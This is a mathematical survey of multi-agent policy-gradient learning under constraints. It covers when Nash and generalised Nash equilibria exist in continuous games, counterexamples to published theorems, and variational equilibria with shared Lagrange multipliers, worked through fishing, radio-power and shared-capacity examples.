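# Multi-agent policy-gradient learning with constrained continuous states and actions: whether equilibria exist and how they are approximated

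## Games played over time with continuous states, continuous actions and limits

Multi-agent policy-gradient learning is a family of methods in which several decision-makers, or players, improve their behaviour at the same time, each taking small steps in the direction that raises its own reward. The players may be firms, countries, robots or programs, and they share an environment that changes with what all of them do. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) uses the example of four radio users who send data over one channel. Each user sets its transmitter power. More power gives a faster connection but drains the battery sooner and interferes with the other three. Power and battery charge are real numbers with lower and upper limits, as quantities in engineering and economics usually are.

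The best setting for one user depends on what the others choose, so in general no combination is best for all four. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no user can gain by changing only their own. This raises the questions of whether an equilibrium exists and whether players who follow their own gradients reach one. In games with finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium always exists if the players may randomise. For continuous states, *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) reports that there are few positive results.

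### The Markov game

The formal model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the environment has a state xₜ, a list of real numbers such as the four battery levels. Each player k out of N picks an action aₖ, also a list of real numbers, and aₜ stands for all the players' actions at step t taken together. A transition rule then produces the next state:

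xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here ξₜ is a random disturbance, such as a fluctuation in how fast a battery drains. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Saldi and colleagues write the same rule as a probability distribution over next states, p(· | x, a).

Player k earns a reward rₖ(xₜ, aₜ) at every step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of one today. The player's return is the average, over all the randomness, of its discounted rewards:

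Jₖ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₖ(xₜ, aₜ) ]

The symbol π stands for the players' policies. A policy πₖ maps the current state to an action or, if the policy is randomised, to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is stationary if it uses the same rule at every step. More general policies may change with time or depend on the whole history of play. Control engineers often minimise costs where economists maximise rewards, but the two formulations differ only in sign.

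Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, supplied an example that the field still uses. Several countries fish one stock of size x. Each season country k catches an amount cₖ ≥ 0 and earns log cₖ, the natural logarithm of its catch. The countries cannot catch more than there is. The fish they leave behind breed, and the next season's stock is

xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ − c₁ − … − c_N)ᵅ, with α between 0 and 1.

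The units make an untouched stock settle at 1, since raising a number below 1 to a power between 0 and 1 makes it larger. With α = ½, two countries and a stock of 0.64, if each country catches 0.14, each earns log 0.14 ≈ −1.97, and the remaining 0.36 grows to √0.36 = 0.6. A catch of zero would give a country a payoff of −∞, so no country ever stops fishing. Amir and Nannerup (2000) stress in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* that the countries do not compete on price. One country's catch affects another only by reducing the stock.

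### Limits at every step, limits on a total, and whose limits they are

Some limits must hold at every step. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues write them as g(xₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 for all t, and require them to hold with probability one. The fishing rule is of this kind: c₁ + … + c_N − x ≤ 0, every season. Other limits apply only to an expected total,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where c(x, a) is now a cost, such as pollution emitted, and d is a budget.

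A budget on the discounted total can allow behaviour that badly breaks a per-step limit. Let γ = 0.9 and let a factory's budget be d = 10. A factory that emits 1 unit at every step has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is within the budget. A factory that emits 10 units at the first step and none afterwards has the same total, but it exceeds a limit of 1 per step. A per-step cap does guarantee that the total stays within the budget if the cap is at most (1 − γ) times the budget. *MDPO* (2026) gives this condition for the policies that are safe under the cap to be a subset of those that are safe under the budget. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) calls the budget version "soft" and defines the cost as the size of the violation, max(h, 0), where h > 0 marks a forbidden state. With that cost, any positive budget allows some violations, and only a budget of zero restores the hard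 limit.

*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) distinguishes private constraints, which involve one player's strategy, from shared ones, which involve every player's. A radio user's maximum power is a private constraint, while the fish stock is a shared one, since whether a country can catch 0.4 depends on what the other country takes. Limits on totals can also be shared or individual. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives the whole team one cost and one budget per episode (a single run of the game), whereas *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) gives each agent its own costs and thresholds. Each agent's cost in the latter model depends on its own action and on the common state, which the other agents also affect, so a player can exceed its own budget because of what another player did.

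### Nash equilibrium and the distance from it

Write π₋ₖ for the policies of everyone except player k. A profile of policies π is a Nash equilibrium if it respects the limits and no player k has an allowed policy πₖ′ with Jₖ(πₖ′, π₋ₖ) > Jₖ(πₖ, π₋ₖ). When the others' choices affect which policies are allowed, the name is generalised Nash equilibrium. The best-response gap measures how far a profile is from this condition:

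Gap(π) = the largest value, over all players k and all allowed πₖ′, of Jₖ(πₖ′, π₋ₖ) − Jₖ(πₖ, π₋ₖ)

*DiffNash* (2026), like much of the recent literature, calls this quantity the Nash gap. It is zero at an equilibrium. An allowed profile with a gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, which is often the most that an algorithm can find or an existence theorem can guarantee.

In a single-step game, two players divide one unit of a resource. Each earns what it takes, and together they may take at most 1. At (0.4, 0.4), either player could move up to 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. At (0.5, 0.5), the gap is zero. At (0.8, 0.8), the players have broken the limit, and the best allowed reply to 0.8 is 0.2, a gain of −0.6. This negative gain doesn't measure closeness to equilibrium, which is why the definition requires an allowed profile. Experiments therefore need to report violations as well as the gap to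 show that a profile is close to equilibrium.

Definitions of equilibrium also differ in how they treat the starting state. Saldi and colleagues define equilibrium for a given initial state, while Valcarcel Macua and colleagues require the equilibrium inequality to hold from every initial state. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, average over a distribution of starting states. A profile can satisfy the averaged condition even if a player could gain by deviating from it when the game starts in one particular state.

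### Open-loop and closed-loop play

In open-loop play, each player commits to a sequence of actions at the start, while in closed-loop (or feedback) play, each player uses a policy that reacts to the current state. A single decision-maker in an environment without randomness loses nothing by committing in advance, because it can foresee every state it will reach. With several players, open-loop and closed-loop play generally have different equilibria, even without randomness.

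de Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, explains the reason with a small example from Starr and Ho. Two players each choose action 0 or 1, twice. The first pair of actions determines both the first costs and the state in which they choose again. The numbers are costs, so lower is better, and player 1 comes first in each pair.

| First actions | First costs | Next state | Equilibrium actions there | Costs there | Total costs |
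|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (2, 5) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 3 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (5, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (5, 3) |

Suppose both players will observe the state after their first actions and play that state's equilibrium. The totals (3, 2) are then not stable, because player 1 would switch its first action to 0. The game would move to state 2, where player 2 would respond with action 1, lowering player 1's total from 3 to 2. The only stable first pair is (0, 1), which gives both players a total of 4. Suppose instead that they commit in advance, player 1 to action 1 twice and player 2 to action 0 twice. If player 1 deviates to reach state 2, player 2 still plays 0 and player 1's total rises to 4. Player 1 therefore has no reason to deviate, and these commitments form an open-loop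 equilibrium with totals (3, 2).

The commitment matters here because in state 2, against action 1, player 2 would lose 4 by keeping its promise and 3 by breaking it. Amir and Nannerup state that, in games without randomness, an open-loop equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may also use policies that depend on the state, but it usually prescribes poor play in states that the players did not expect to reach. Many authors therefore require more of a closed-loop equilibrium. *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (2026) uses the standard requirement, Markov perfection, under which the policies must form an equilibrium starting from every state and time.

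With continuous actions, the same effect appears as an extra term in a derivative. In the fishing example, if country 1 leaves 0.05 more fish in the sea, the next stock is √0.41 ≈ 0.640 instead of 0.6. If country 2 has committed to a fixed catch, country 1 can use the whole gain of 0.04. If country 2's policy is to take a quarter of the stock, it takes a quarter of the gain, so country 1 has less reason to leave fish. In the equations of *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025), the extra term is the slope of the other player's policy multiplied by what a small change in that player's action is worth to the first player. The term vanishes in two-player zero-sum games because the opponent has already chosen an action where a small change is worth nothing to itself, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, the change is worth nothing to the first player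 either. Outside zero-sum games, the two kinds of equilibrium are often far apart.

Randomness makes closed-loop play preferable, since a sequence of actions fixed in advance cannot adapt to a battery that drains faster than expected. Policy-gradient methods normally train closed-loop policies.

### The policy-gradient update

To learn by gradients, a player needs a policy with adjustable numbers in it. Call player k's numbers wₖ. They might be a single fraction, as in the rule "catch wₖ times the stock", or all the weights of a neural network. One player's update is

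wₖ ← wₖ + η ∇ₖJₖ(w)

The arrow means "replace the left side by the right". Jₖ(w) is player k's return when everyone uses the policies given by the full list of parameters w = (w₁, …, w_N). The step size η sets how far the parameters move. The gradient ∇ₖJₖ contains the slope of that return in each of player k's own parameters, with the other players' parameters held fixed. The other players' policies still react to the state, so the gradient includes the reactions that distinguish closed-loop from open-loop play.

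When all the players learn at once, the update becomes

w ← w + η v(w), where v(w) = (∇₁J₁(w), …, ∇_N J_N(w)).

Li and colleagues call this stacked vector the pseudo-gradient, though theirs has the opposite sign because they use costs instead of returns. It is called "pseudo" because each block of v is the gradient of a different player's return, so v need not be the gradient of any one function, and there may be no quantity that improves with every step. If w must stay inside a permitted set, a projection after each step moves it to the nearest permitted point. A rest point is a profile that a step, together with any projection, leaves unchanged.

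Two sellers offer quantities w₁ and w₂ of one good at the price 1 − w₁ − w₂. Seller 1 earns w₁(1 − w₁ − w₂), which has slope 1 − 2w₁ − w₂ in w₁, and seller 2's formulas are the same with w₁ and w₂ swapped. At (0.1, 0.5) the slopes are 0.3 and −0.1, so a gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the sellers to (0.13, 0.49). Both slopes are zero at (⅓, ⅓), so the updates stop there, and in this game that point is also the equilibrium. Real learners rarely have such formulas, so they estimate the slopes from sampled play. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) studies the independent version, in which each agent sees only the shared state and its own actions and rewards.

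### Four difficulties

When a player has only a few actions, it can find its best response by trying them all, and linear programming solves finite two-player zero-sum games. A player cannot try every continuous action, and a grid helps only in low dimensions. With ten action components and a hundred values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ combinations for each state. The best-response gap is also hard to measure exactly, because doing so requires solving each player's control problem. Training one player against fixed opponents gives only a lower bound on that player's gap, since the search may miss a better deviation.

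Each learner's problem also changes as the others learn. In the sellers' game, the best reply to 0.5 is 0.25, but after one step the rival is at 0.49 and the best reply is 0.255. This change is harmless, but in other games the players keep adjusting to one another without settling. Li and colleagues report that simultaneous policy gradients often become unstable or enter limit cycles, even when the rewards and the transition rule are smooth.

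Under shared limits, unlike in single-agent learning, another player's move can rule out an action that was previously allowed. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (2026) attributes such coupling to shared resources, communication constraints and aggregate limits. If the two players who divide one unit each take 0.4, either can go up to 0.6 while the other stays at 0.4. If both go up to 0.6 at once, they take 1.2 in total, so checking each player's step separately does not guarantee that the shared limit holds.

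Finally, returns are rarely concave in the policy parameters, so a point with zero slope may not be a maximum. Suppose one player takes a fraction w of a stock in each round, the stock does not regrow, and the player is rewarded only for the third catch. The policy, transition rule and reward are all linear, yet the return is proportional to w(1 − w)² because the parameter acts again at every step. The best choice is w = ⅓. At w = 1 the player takes everything in the first round and gets the worst possible return, zero, but the slope is also zero, so gradient ascent started there never moves. For zero-sum games without this concavity, Gupta and colleagues note that existing solvers can find only local equilibria, where no player can gain from a small change of policy but one might gain from a large change, and that even local equilibria may not exist.

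## Equilibrium when one player's choice limits what others may do

Players can restrict one another even in a game that lasts a single step. Such a game has no state to track, so x here lists the players' choices. Player k picks xₖ from a fixed set Xₖ and earns uₖ(x). The others' choices, x₋ₖ, limit player k to a subset Cₖ(x₋ₖ) of Xₖ, which may be empty. A generalised Nash equilibrium is an x such that, for every player k, xₖ belongs to Cₖ(x₋ₖ) and uₖ(x) ≥ uₖ(xₖ′, x₋ₖ) for every xₖ′ in Cₖ(x₋ₖ).

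Such games often have many equilibria. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) gives an example in which player 1 wants x to be as close as possible to 1, player 2 wants y to be as close as possible to 0.5, and together they must keep x + y ≤ 1. At (0.7, 0.3), both players want to increase their values but neither can, so this is an equilibrium. So is every other point on the line x + y = 1 with x between 0.5 and 1. The point (0.4, 0.6) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would lower y to 0.5. Because the full set of equilibria is hard to compute in general, work such as *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) looks only for variational equilibria, at which each shared constraint has the same Lagrange multiplier for every player.

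Some theorists doubted that the model describes a game. Ichiishi, whom Facchinei and Kanzow quote, called it a "pseudo-game" in 1983, because each player must know the others' choices before it can know its own options. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the model can still be used to design rules. For example, engineers who divide transmission power among the wires of a telephone cable compute the equilibrium and impose it without anyone playing the game. The objection also applies much less to players who adjust in small steps, since they can observe how close they are to a limit before they move again.

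### Debreu: every player always has an allowed reply

Gérard Debreu proved a general existence theorem for these games in 1952. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem*, state its premises, which must hold for every player k:

- Xₖ is a closed, bounded and convex set of lists of real numbers.
- uₖ is continuous in all the choices and quasi-concave in xₖ, which means that a mixture of two of player k's choices never pays less than the worse of the two.
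- Cₖ(x₋ₖ) is nonempty and convex whatever the others choose, and it varies continuously with x₋ₖ.

Under these premises, an equilibrium exists in which no player randomises. The proof uses the set of each player's best allowed replies to each profile. The premises ensure that these sets are nonempty and convex, and that a limit of best replies is itself a best reply. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, there is then a profile in which every player's choice is a best reply to that profile, which makes it an equilibrium.

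Simple games show what goes wrong without each premise. A player who maximises x over all numbers strictly below 1 has no best choice, because the set is not closed. Quasi-concavity fails in the next example. Suppose player 1 chooses x to maximise (x − y)² and player 2 chooses y to minimise it, both on the interval from 0 to 1. Player 2's best choice is always y = x, but player 1 can then do better by moving at least ½ away, so no pair is an equilibrium. The same payoffs also have no equilibrium if both players may choose only 0 or 1, this time because the sets of choices are not convex.

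Continuity of the allowed replies has two halves. The upper half requires that a limit of allowed replies is also allowed. The lower half, known as lower semicontinuity, requires that after a small change in the others' choices, player k still has an allowed reply close to each one it had before. Suppose player 1 may choose any x from 0 to 1 if y is exactly 0, but must choose x = 0 if y is positive. Player 1 maximises x, and player 2 wants y as close as possible to x. If y = 0, player 1 picks 1 and player 2 wants to follow. If y is positive, player 1 must pick 0 and player 2 wants to return to 0. No equilibrium exists, although every premise except lower semicontinuity holds. Any increase in y from 0 leaves player 1 with only x = 0, so its best reply jumps from 1 to 0.

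Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, report that this half of the premise is rarely easy to verify when the players' choices are functions, as in models of energy markets tied to the physical flow of gas or electricity.

The summary of Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (reprinted 2013) lists Nash's existence theorem and the solution of two-person zero-sum games as special cases of his theorem. Arrow and Debreu used it in 1954 to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. In that economy, other people's choices determine the prices and income that limit what a consumer can afford.

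The requirement that a reply always exist can fail even in a simple game. Suppose the two players who divide one unit must each take at least 0.2. If one takes 0.9, the other has no allowed reply. Limiting both players' ranges to between 0.2 and 0.8 fixes this without removing any allowed profile, but some other games cannot be fixed this way.

### A game with allowed profiles and no equilibrium

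Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 maximises x subject to x ≤ y + ½, and player 2 minimises y subject to y ≥ 2x. Each player must satisfy only their own limit. Many profiles, including (0, 0), satisfy both limits.

From (0, 0), player 1 can raise x to ½. Player 2's limit then requires y ≥ 1, so player 2 moves to y = 1. Player 1's limit now allows any x up to 1.5, and player 1 moves to x = 1, the top of its range. Player 2's limit then requires y ≥ 2, which is outside player 2's range, so player 2 has no allowed move.

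No starting point leads to an equilibrium, because none exists. In an equilibrium, player 1 must choose the largest x allowed, which is the smaller of y + ½ and 1, so x is at least ½. Player 2 has no allowed choice if x is above ½, so x must equal ½ and y must equal 1. But at y = 1, player 1 would move to x = 1.

The payoffs and limits are linear, and the profiles that satisfy both limits form a convex set. Only one of Debreu's premises fails, because player 2 has no allowed reply when x is above ½. If player 1 could choose x only up to ½, that premise would hold and (½, 1) would be an equilibrium.

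*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an even shorter example. Two players each choose a number and want it as low as possible, but each player's constraint requires the other's number to be at least ½. At any profile that satisfies both constraints, either player can lower its own number to 0 without violating its own constraint, so no such profile is an equilibrium.

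Another response is to change what counts as a solution. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) proposes relaxing the individual limits and adding a penalty to the payoffs. If the penalty is 2 for each unit by which a player in the unit-square game breaks its limit, then (1, 1) is an equilibrium. Player 2 falls short of its limit by 1 and incurs a penalty of 2, but lowering y would save less than it adds to the penalty. The drawback is that the equilibrium breaks a limit, which may be acceptable for a budget limit but not for one that prevents collisions.

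### Rosen: shared limits and a convex allowed set

*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) covers games in which all players share one set S of allowed profiles. Player k may reply with any choice that keeps the whole profile in S. An equilibrium exists if S is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, and if each player's payoff is continuous in all the choices and concave in the player's own. Players don't need to have an allowed reply to profiles outside S. The game in which both players must take at least 0.2 qualifies without any trimming, because its allowed profiles form a triangle.

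The proof replaces the separate best replies with one joint problem. For a profile x in S, look for the profile y in S that maximises

u₁(y₁, x₋₁) + … + u_N(y_N, x₋_N),

the sum of what the players would earn if each changed its own choice from xₖ to yₖ while the others stayed put. The search always runs over the same set S, so the difficulty with reply sets that jump or disappear doesn't arise. Kakutani's theorem gives a profile x* that solves its own problem. Suppose some player k could still gain by an allowed change. Because the limits are shared, the changed profile would lie in S. The sum would be higher there, since player k's term would rise and the others would stay the same. That contradicts the choice of x*, so x* is an equilibrium.

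In this argument, concavity makes the set of maximisers convex. Quasi-concavity would not be enough, because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Kakutani's theorem also requires S to be convex. Without convexity, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, the matching chase described above has none if S consists only of the four corners of the unit square. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* instead reduces Rosen's game to a classical one and derives the result from Arrow and Debreu's.

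The limits must be shared because otherwise a player could obey its own limit but leave S by breaking another player's. In the unit-square game, player 1's move from (0, 0) to (½, 0) respects its own limit and breaks player 2's. If both limits applied to both players, player 1 could not make this move. The payoffs would be unchanged and the allowed set would still be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (½, 1), but every point on the edge from (0, 0) to (½, 1) would be an equilibrium, whereas the game with separate limits has none.

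Bongarti and Hintermüller try to extend Rosen's advantage to limits that are not shared. Their theorem requires that the set of all pairs of a profile and an allowed joint reply to it be convex, that some profile satisfy every limit, and that the usual conditions on payoffs hold. The unit-square game meets these requirements and has no equilibrium, so the theorem is false as stated. The proof fails at its first step, which assumes that at any profile that is not an equilibrium, some joint reply within all the limits raises the sum of the payoffs. At (0, 0), a joint reply (x′, y′) changes the sum by x′ − y′. If the reply must itself satisfy all the limits, player 2's limit requires y′ ≥ 2x′, so the sum cannot rise.

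### Convexity in each player's own choice

Many shared limits do not produce a convex set. One of Jordan and Kamgarpour's test games has the limit x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15 on two efforts between 0 and 1. The profiles (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are allowed, but their midpoint (0.575, 0.575) is not, because its product is 0.33. Rosen's theorem doesn't apply without convexity, but Debreu's still does because an effort of 0 is always an allowed reply. Similar limits arise when players randomise over finitely many actions and share a cap on an expected cost, which is linear in each player's own probabilities but contains products of different players' probabilities.

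Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem is for shared limits of the form cⱼ(x) ≥ αⱼ, where αⱼ is a fixed threshold. As in the other theorems, each Xₖ is closed, bounded and convex, and the payoffs and limits are continuous. Some profile must be allowed, and two further premises must hold:

- Every payoff uₖ and every limit function cⱼ is concave in each player's own choice, with the others' choices held fixed.
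- At every allowed profile, each player can move its own choice in some direction that loosens all the limits that are exactly tight there.

Each player's allowed replies form a convex set because the constraint functions are concave, and the best replies form a convex set because the payoffs are also concave. The condition on directions is a player-by-player version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition from constrained optimisation. It keeps the set of allowed replies from changing abruptly as the other players' choices change.

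Their example of such a jump is the limit (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) ≥ 0 on the unit square. The allowed set is two smaller squares that touch at the centre. Player 2 may choose x₂ from 0 to ½ when x₁ = 0.49, from 0 to 1 when x₁ = ½, and from ½ to 1 when x₁ = 0.51. At the centre the limit is tight and its slope is zero for both players, so no direction loosens it.

A jump of this kind breaks the proof, but an equilibrium may still exist. If both players earn x₁(1 − x₂) on this set, then (½, 0) is an equilibrium, because player 1 cannot go above ½ while x₂ = 0, and player 2 already has the best possible choice. An earlier version of the paper claimed that this game had no equilibrium, but the current version no longer does.

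If all players earn the same continuous payoff, and their shared allowed set is nonempty, closed and bounded, then the game has an equilibrium. The payoff reaches its maximum at some profile in the set, and that profile is an equilibrium because any allowed change by one player leads to another profile in the set, where the payoff is no higher. The set need not be convex, but the limits must be shared, since otherwise one player's allowed change could break another's limit and so leave the set.

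### An allowed set that the older theorems miss

Jordan and Kamgarpour also give a set of allowed profiles to which neither Debreu's theorem nor Rosen's applies. On the unit square, the product (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The allowed profiles form two separate curved bands, one in the upper right of the square and one in the lower left. For x₁ = 0.8, player 2 may choose from roughly 0.53 to 0.80. For x₁ = ½, the product is zero and player 2 has no allowed reply, so Debreu's theorem does not apply. Cutting the middle out of player 1's range would not fix this, because the remaining range would not be convex. Rosen's theorem does not apply because the set of allowed profiles is not convex either, since it contains (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) but not their midpoint (½, ½).

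The premises of the newer theorem hold because the product is linear in each player's own number, only one of its two bounds can be tight at a time, and its slopes, x₂ − ½ and x₁ − ½, are never zero on the bands.

The proof works on one connected piece of the allowed set, here one band. A single player's move cannot carry the profile from one piece to another, because the player's allowed replies form an unbroken set. For two players, the argument runs as follows:

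1. Slide player 2's choice to the middle of its allowed replies, for every profile in the band at once. The band shrinks to a curve. The condition on directions ensures that the middle moves continuously as x₁ changes.
2. Slide every point along the curve to one fixed point. The band has now shrunk continuously to a point without leaving itself. A set that can do this is contractible.
3. Let the players reply one after another, each choosing its best allowed reply to the current profile. Simultaneous replies could leave the band, but replies in turn cannot. Subtracting a small multiple of the square of each player's choice from its payoff makes each best reply unique and continuous.
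4. Apply a fixed-point theorem that goes back to Eilenberg and Montgomery (1946) and Begle (1950). Every continuous map from a closed, bounded and contractible set into itself leaves some point where it is, provided the set is also locally contractible, which means that a small enough patch around any point can shrink to a point without straying far from it. The band, which lies between two continuous curves, has this property. If a full round of replies leaves a profile unchanged, no player moved in its turn, so that profile is an equilibrium of the slightly altered game.
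5. Shrink the alteration to zero. The equilibria have a limit point, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

Suppose player 1 maximises x₁ and player 2 minimises x₂. If they take turns replying to each other from (0.8, 0.8), they move to about (0.803, 0.530) and then to (1, 0.518), where neither can improve. From (0.2, 0.2), they move to (0.470, 0) and then stop at (0.482, 0). Each band has its own equilibrium, as the proof implies, and the starting point determines which one the players reach.

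An equilibrium can be hard to find even when it exists. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that with limits of this type, even finding an allowed profile is NP-hard, so their log-barrier learning method starts from a profile already known to be allowed. Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, also replace convexity with topology. They extend an existence result by Leigh Tesfatsion to games in which players restrict one another, by recasting the search for an equilibrium as a question of whether two maps agree at some point.

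### Where the newer theorem fails

Jordan and Kamgarpour state their theorem for choices with any number of components, but it is false in that generality. A game in which each player's choice has two components is a counterexample.

Player 1 chooses a point p in the plane and player 2 a point q, both at a distance of at most 1 from the origin. Together the points must satisfy p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ ≥ ½, which keeps each at least ½ from the origin and their directions at most 60 degrees apart. Player 1 earns q₁p₂ − q₂p₁, which is positive when p lies anticlockwise of q, and player 2 earns the negative of this amount. Each player therefore wants their own point to be anticlockwise of the other's. If q is at distance 1, player 1's best reply is to place p at distance 1, 60 degrees anticlockwise of q. Player 2's best reply is then to move q 60 degrees anticlockwise of p, so alternating best replies never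 settle.

No equilibrium exists. Let |p| and |q| be the distances of p and q from the origin. For any allowed q, player 1 can get a payoff of √(|q|² − ¼), which is never negative. Likewise, for any allowed p, player 2 can get √(|p|² − ¼). The players' payoffs always add up to zero, so in an equilibrium both of these amounts must be zero, which means |p| = |q| = ½. But then p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ is at most ¼, which breaks the limit.

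All the theorem's premises hold in this game, but the claim that each connected piece of the allowed set is contractible fails. The payoffs and the limit are linear in each player's own point. The slope of the limit is q in p and p in q, and neither is ever zero on the allowed set. The allowed set is a kind of ring, because the two points can move together around the origin but can never pass through it. Sliding p to the middle of its allowed replies lines it up with q, and then sliding q to the middle of its own replies keeps that direction, so the result is a circle of profiles instead of a single one.

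Such a ring is impossible when two players each choose one number, because it would have to surround a hole in the plane, and a straight line through the hole would split one player's allowed replies into two parts. The proof is therefore sound in this case, which includes the two bands. A policy usually has many parameters, so an existence result for policies under shared, non-convex limits would need at least one more assumption to rule out rings.

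## Variational equilibrium and the common price of a shared limit

When a shared limit produces a line of equilibria, an existence proof doesn't show which one the players or an algorithm will reach. Most papers select a variational equilibrium, at which every player faces the same price (Lagrange multiplier) for a shared limit. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) calls this choice the de facto standard and notes that many papers make it without saying so.

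In the earlier game, player 1 wants 1 unit, player 2 wants ½, and they share the limit x + y ≤ 1. Their costs are (x − 1)² and (y − ½)², and neither x nor y can be negative. The equilibria are the points (x, 1 − x) with x from ½ to 1, and only (¾, ¼) is variational.

### One inequality for all the players

Write z = (z₁, …, z_N) for a full profile of choices, S for the shared set of allowed profiles, and θₖ(z) for player k's cost. Suppose that S is closed and convex and that each cost is differentiable, and convex in the player's own choice. The pseudo-gradient is now built from costs:

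F(z) = (∇₁θ₁(z), …, ∇_Nθ_N(z))

The variational inequality asks for a profile z* in S such that

F(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z in S.

The left side multiplies each player's slope by the change in that player's choice and adds up the results. To first order, each product is the change in that player's cost if it made its part of the move from z* to z while the others stayed at z*. Facchinei and Kanzow call a solution a variational equilibrium.

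Every solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. If z differs from z* only in player k's choice, all the other terms are zero, and the inequality reduces to ∇ₖθₖ(z*) · (zₖ − zₖ*) ≥ 0. Because θₖ is convex in zₖ, player k cannot lower this cost by any allowed change. But not every generalised Nash equilibrium is a solution, because the inequality must also hold when several players change their choices at once.

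In the shared-capacity game, F = (2x − 2, 2y − 1). At the equilibrium (0.6, 0.4), F equals (−0.8, −0.2). For a joint move to (0.7, 0.3), the left side of the inequality is −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.06, so the inequality fails. At (¾, ¼), F equals (−½, −½) and the left side is ½(1 − x − y), which is never negative on the allowed set, so the inequality holds.

Facchinei and Kanzow report that a profile is a variational equilibrium exactly when it solves its own joint problem in Rosen's existence proof. At (0.6, 0.4) the costs sum to 0.17, and the best joint reply, (¾, ¼), would lower the sum by 0.045 to 0.125. The point (0.6, 0.4) is therefore not a variational equilibrium, although its best-response gap is zero.

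Gradient play selects the same equilibrium if it projects the whole profile back onto S. From (0.6, 0.4), a step of size 0.1 down the cost gradients leads to (0.68, 0.42), which exceeds the capacity by 0.1. The nearest allowed point is (0.63, 0.37), so the players leave (0.6, 0.4), even though it is an equilibrium, and drift towards (¾, ¼), where the projection cancels each step. If each player instead limited its own step to the capacity left by the other's current choice, neither would leave (0.6, 0.4).

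Without convexity, a solution of the variational inequality may not be an equilibrium. In the first examples, one player's return is proportional to w(1 − w)². Its slope is zero at w = 1, so that choice satisfies the variational inequality although it gives the worst possible return. *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) therefore starts from the joint problem instead of the gradients, and looks for the allowed profile with the smallest total disequilibrium.

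### Why the multipliers are equal

A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which a player's lowest possible cost would fall if a limit were slightly looser. Economists call it a shadow price. Let the shared limit be g(z) ≤ 0, with g convex and differentiable. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for player k are

∇ₖθₖ(z) + λₖ∇ₖg(z) = 0, with λₖ ≥ 0, and λₖ = 0 unless g(z) = 0.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions hold at every equilibrium if the limit is linear or satisfies a regularity condition such as Slater's, which requires that some choice satisfy the limit strictly. Each player solves its own problem, so each has its own multiplier.

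In the variational inequality, z* minimises the linear function F(z*) · z over S. The limit appears only once in this problem, so it has a single multiplier λ. The KKT condition is F(z*) + λ∇g(z*) = 0, and block k of this equation is player k's condition with λₖ = λ.

The argument also runs backwards. If all the players share one λ, then for any allowed z,

F(z*) · (z − z*) = −λ∇g(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ −λ(g(z) − g(z*)) = −λg(z) ≥ 0.

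The first inequality uses the convexity of g, and the next step uses λg(z*) = 0. So under convexity and regularity, an equilibrium is variational exactly when each shared limit can have the same multiplier for every player. Private limits such as x ≥ 0 have their own multipliers.

In the shared-capacity game, player 1's condition is 2(x − 1) + λ₁ = 0 and player 2's is 2(y − ½) + λ₂ = 0. On the line x + y = 1, these conditions give λ₁ = 2(1 − x) and λ₂ = 2x − 1. The two multipliers are equal only at x = ¾, where both are ½.

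| Equilibrium | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | λ₁ | λ₂ | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.170 |
| (¾, ¼) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
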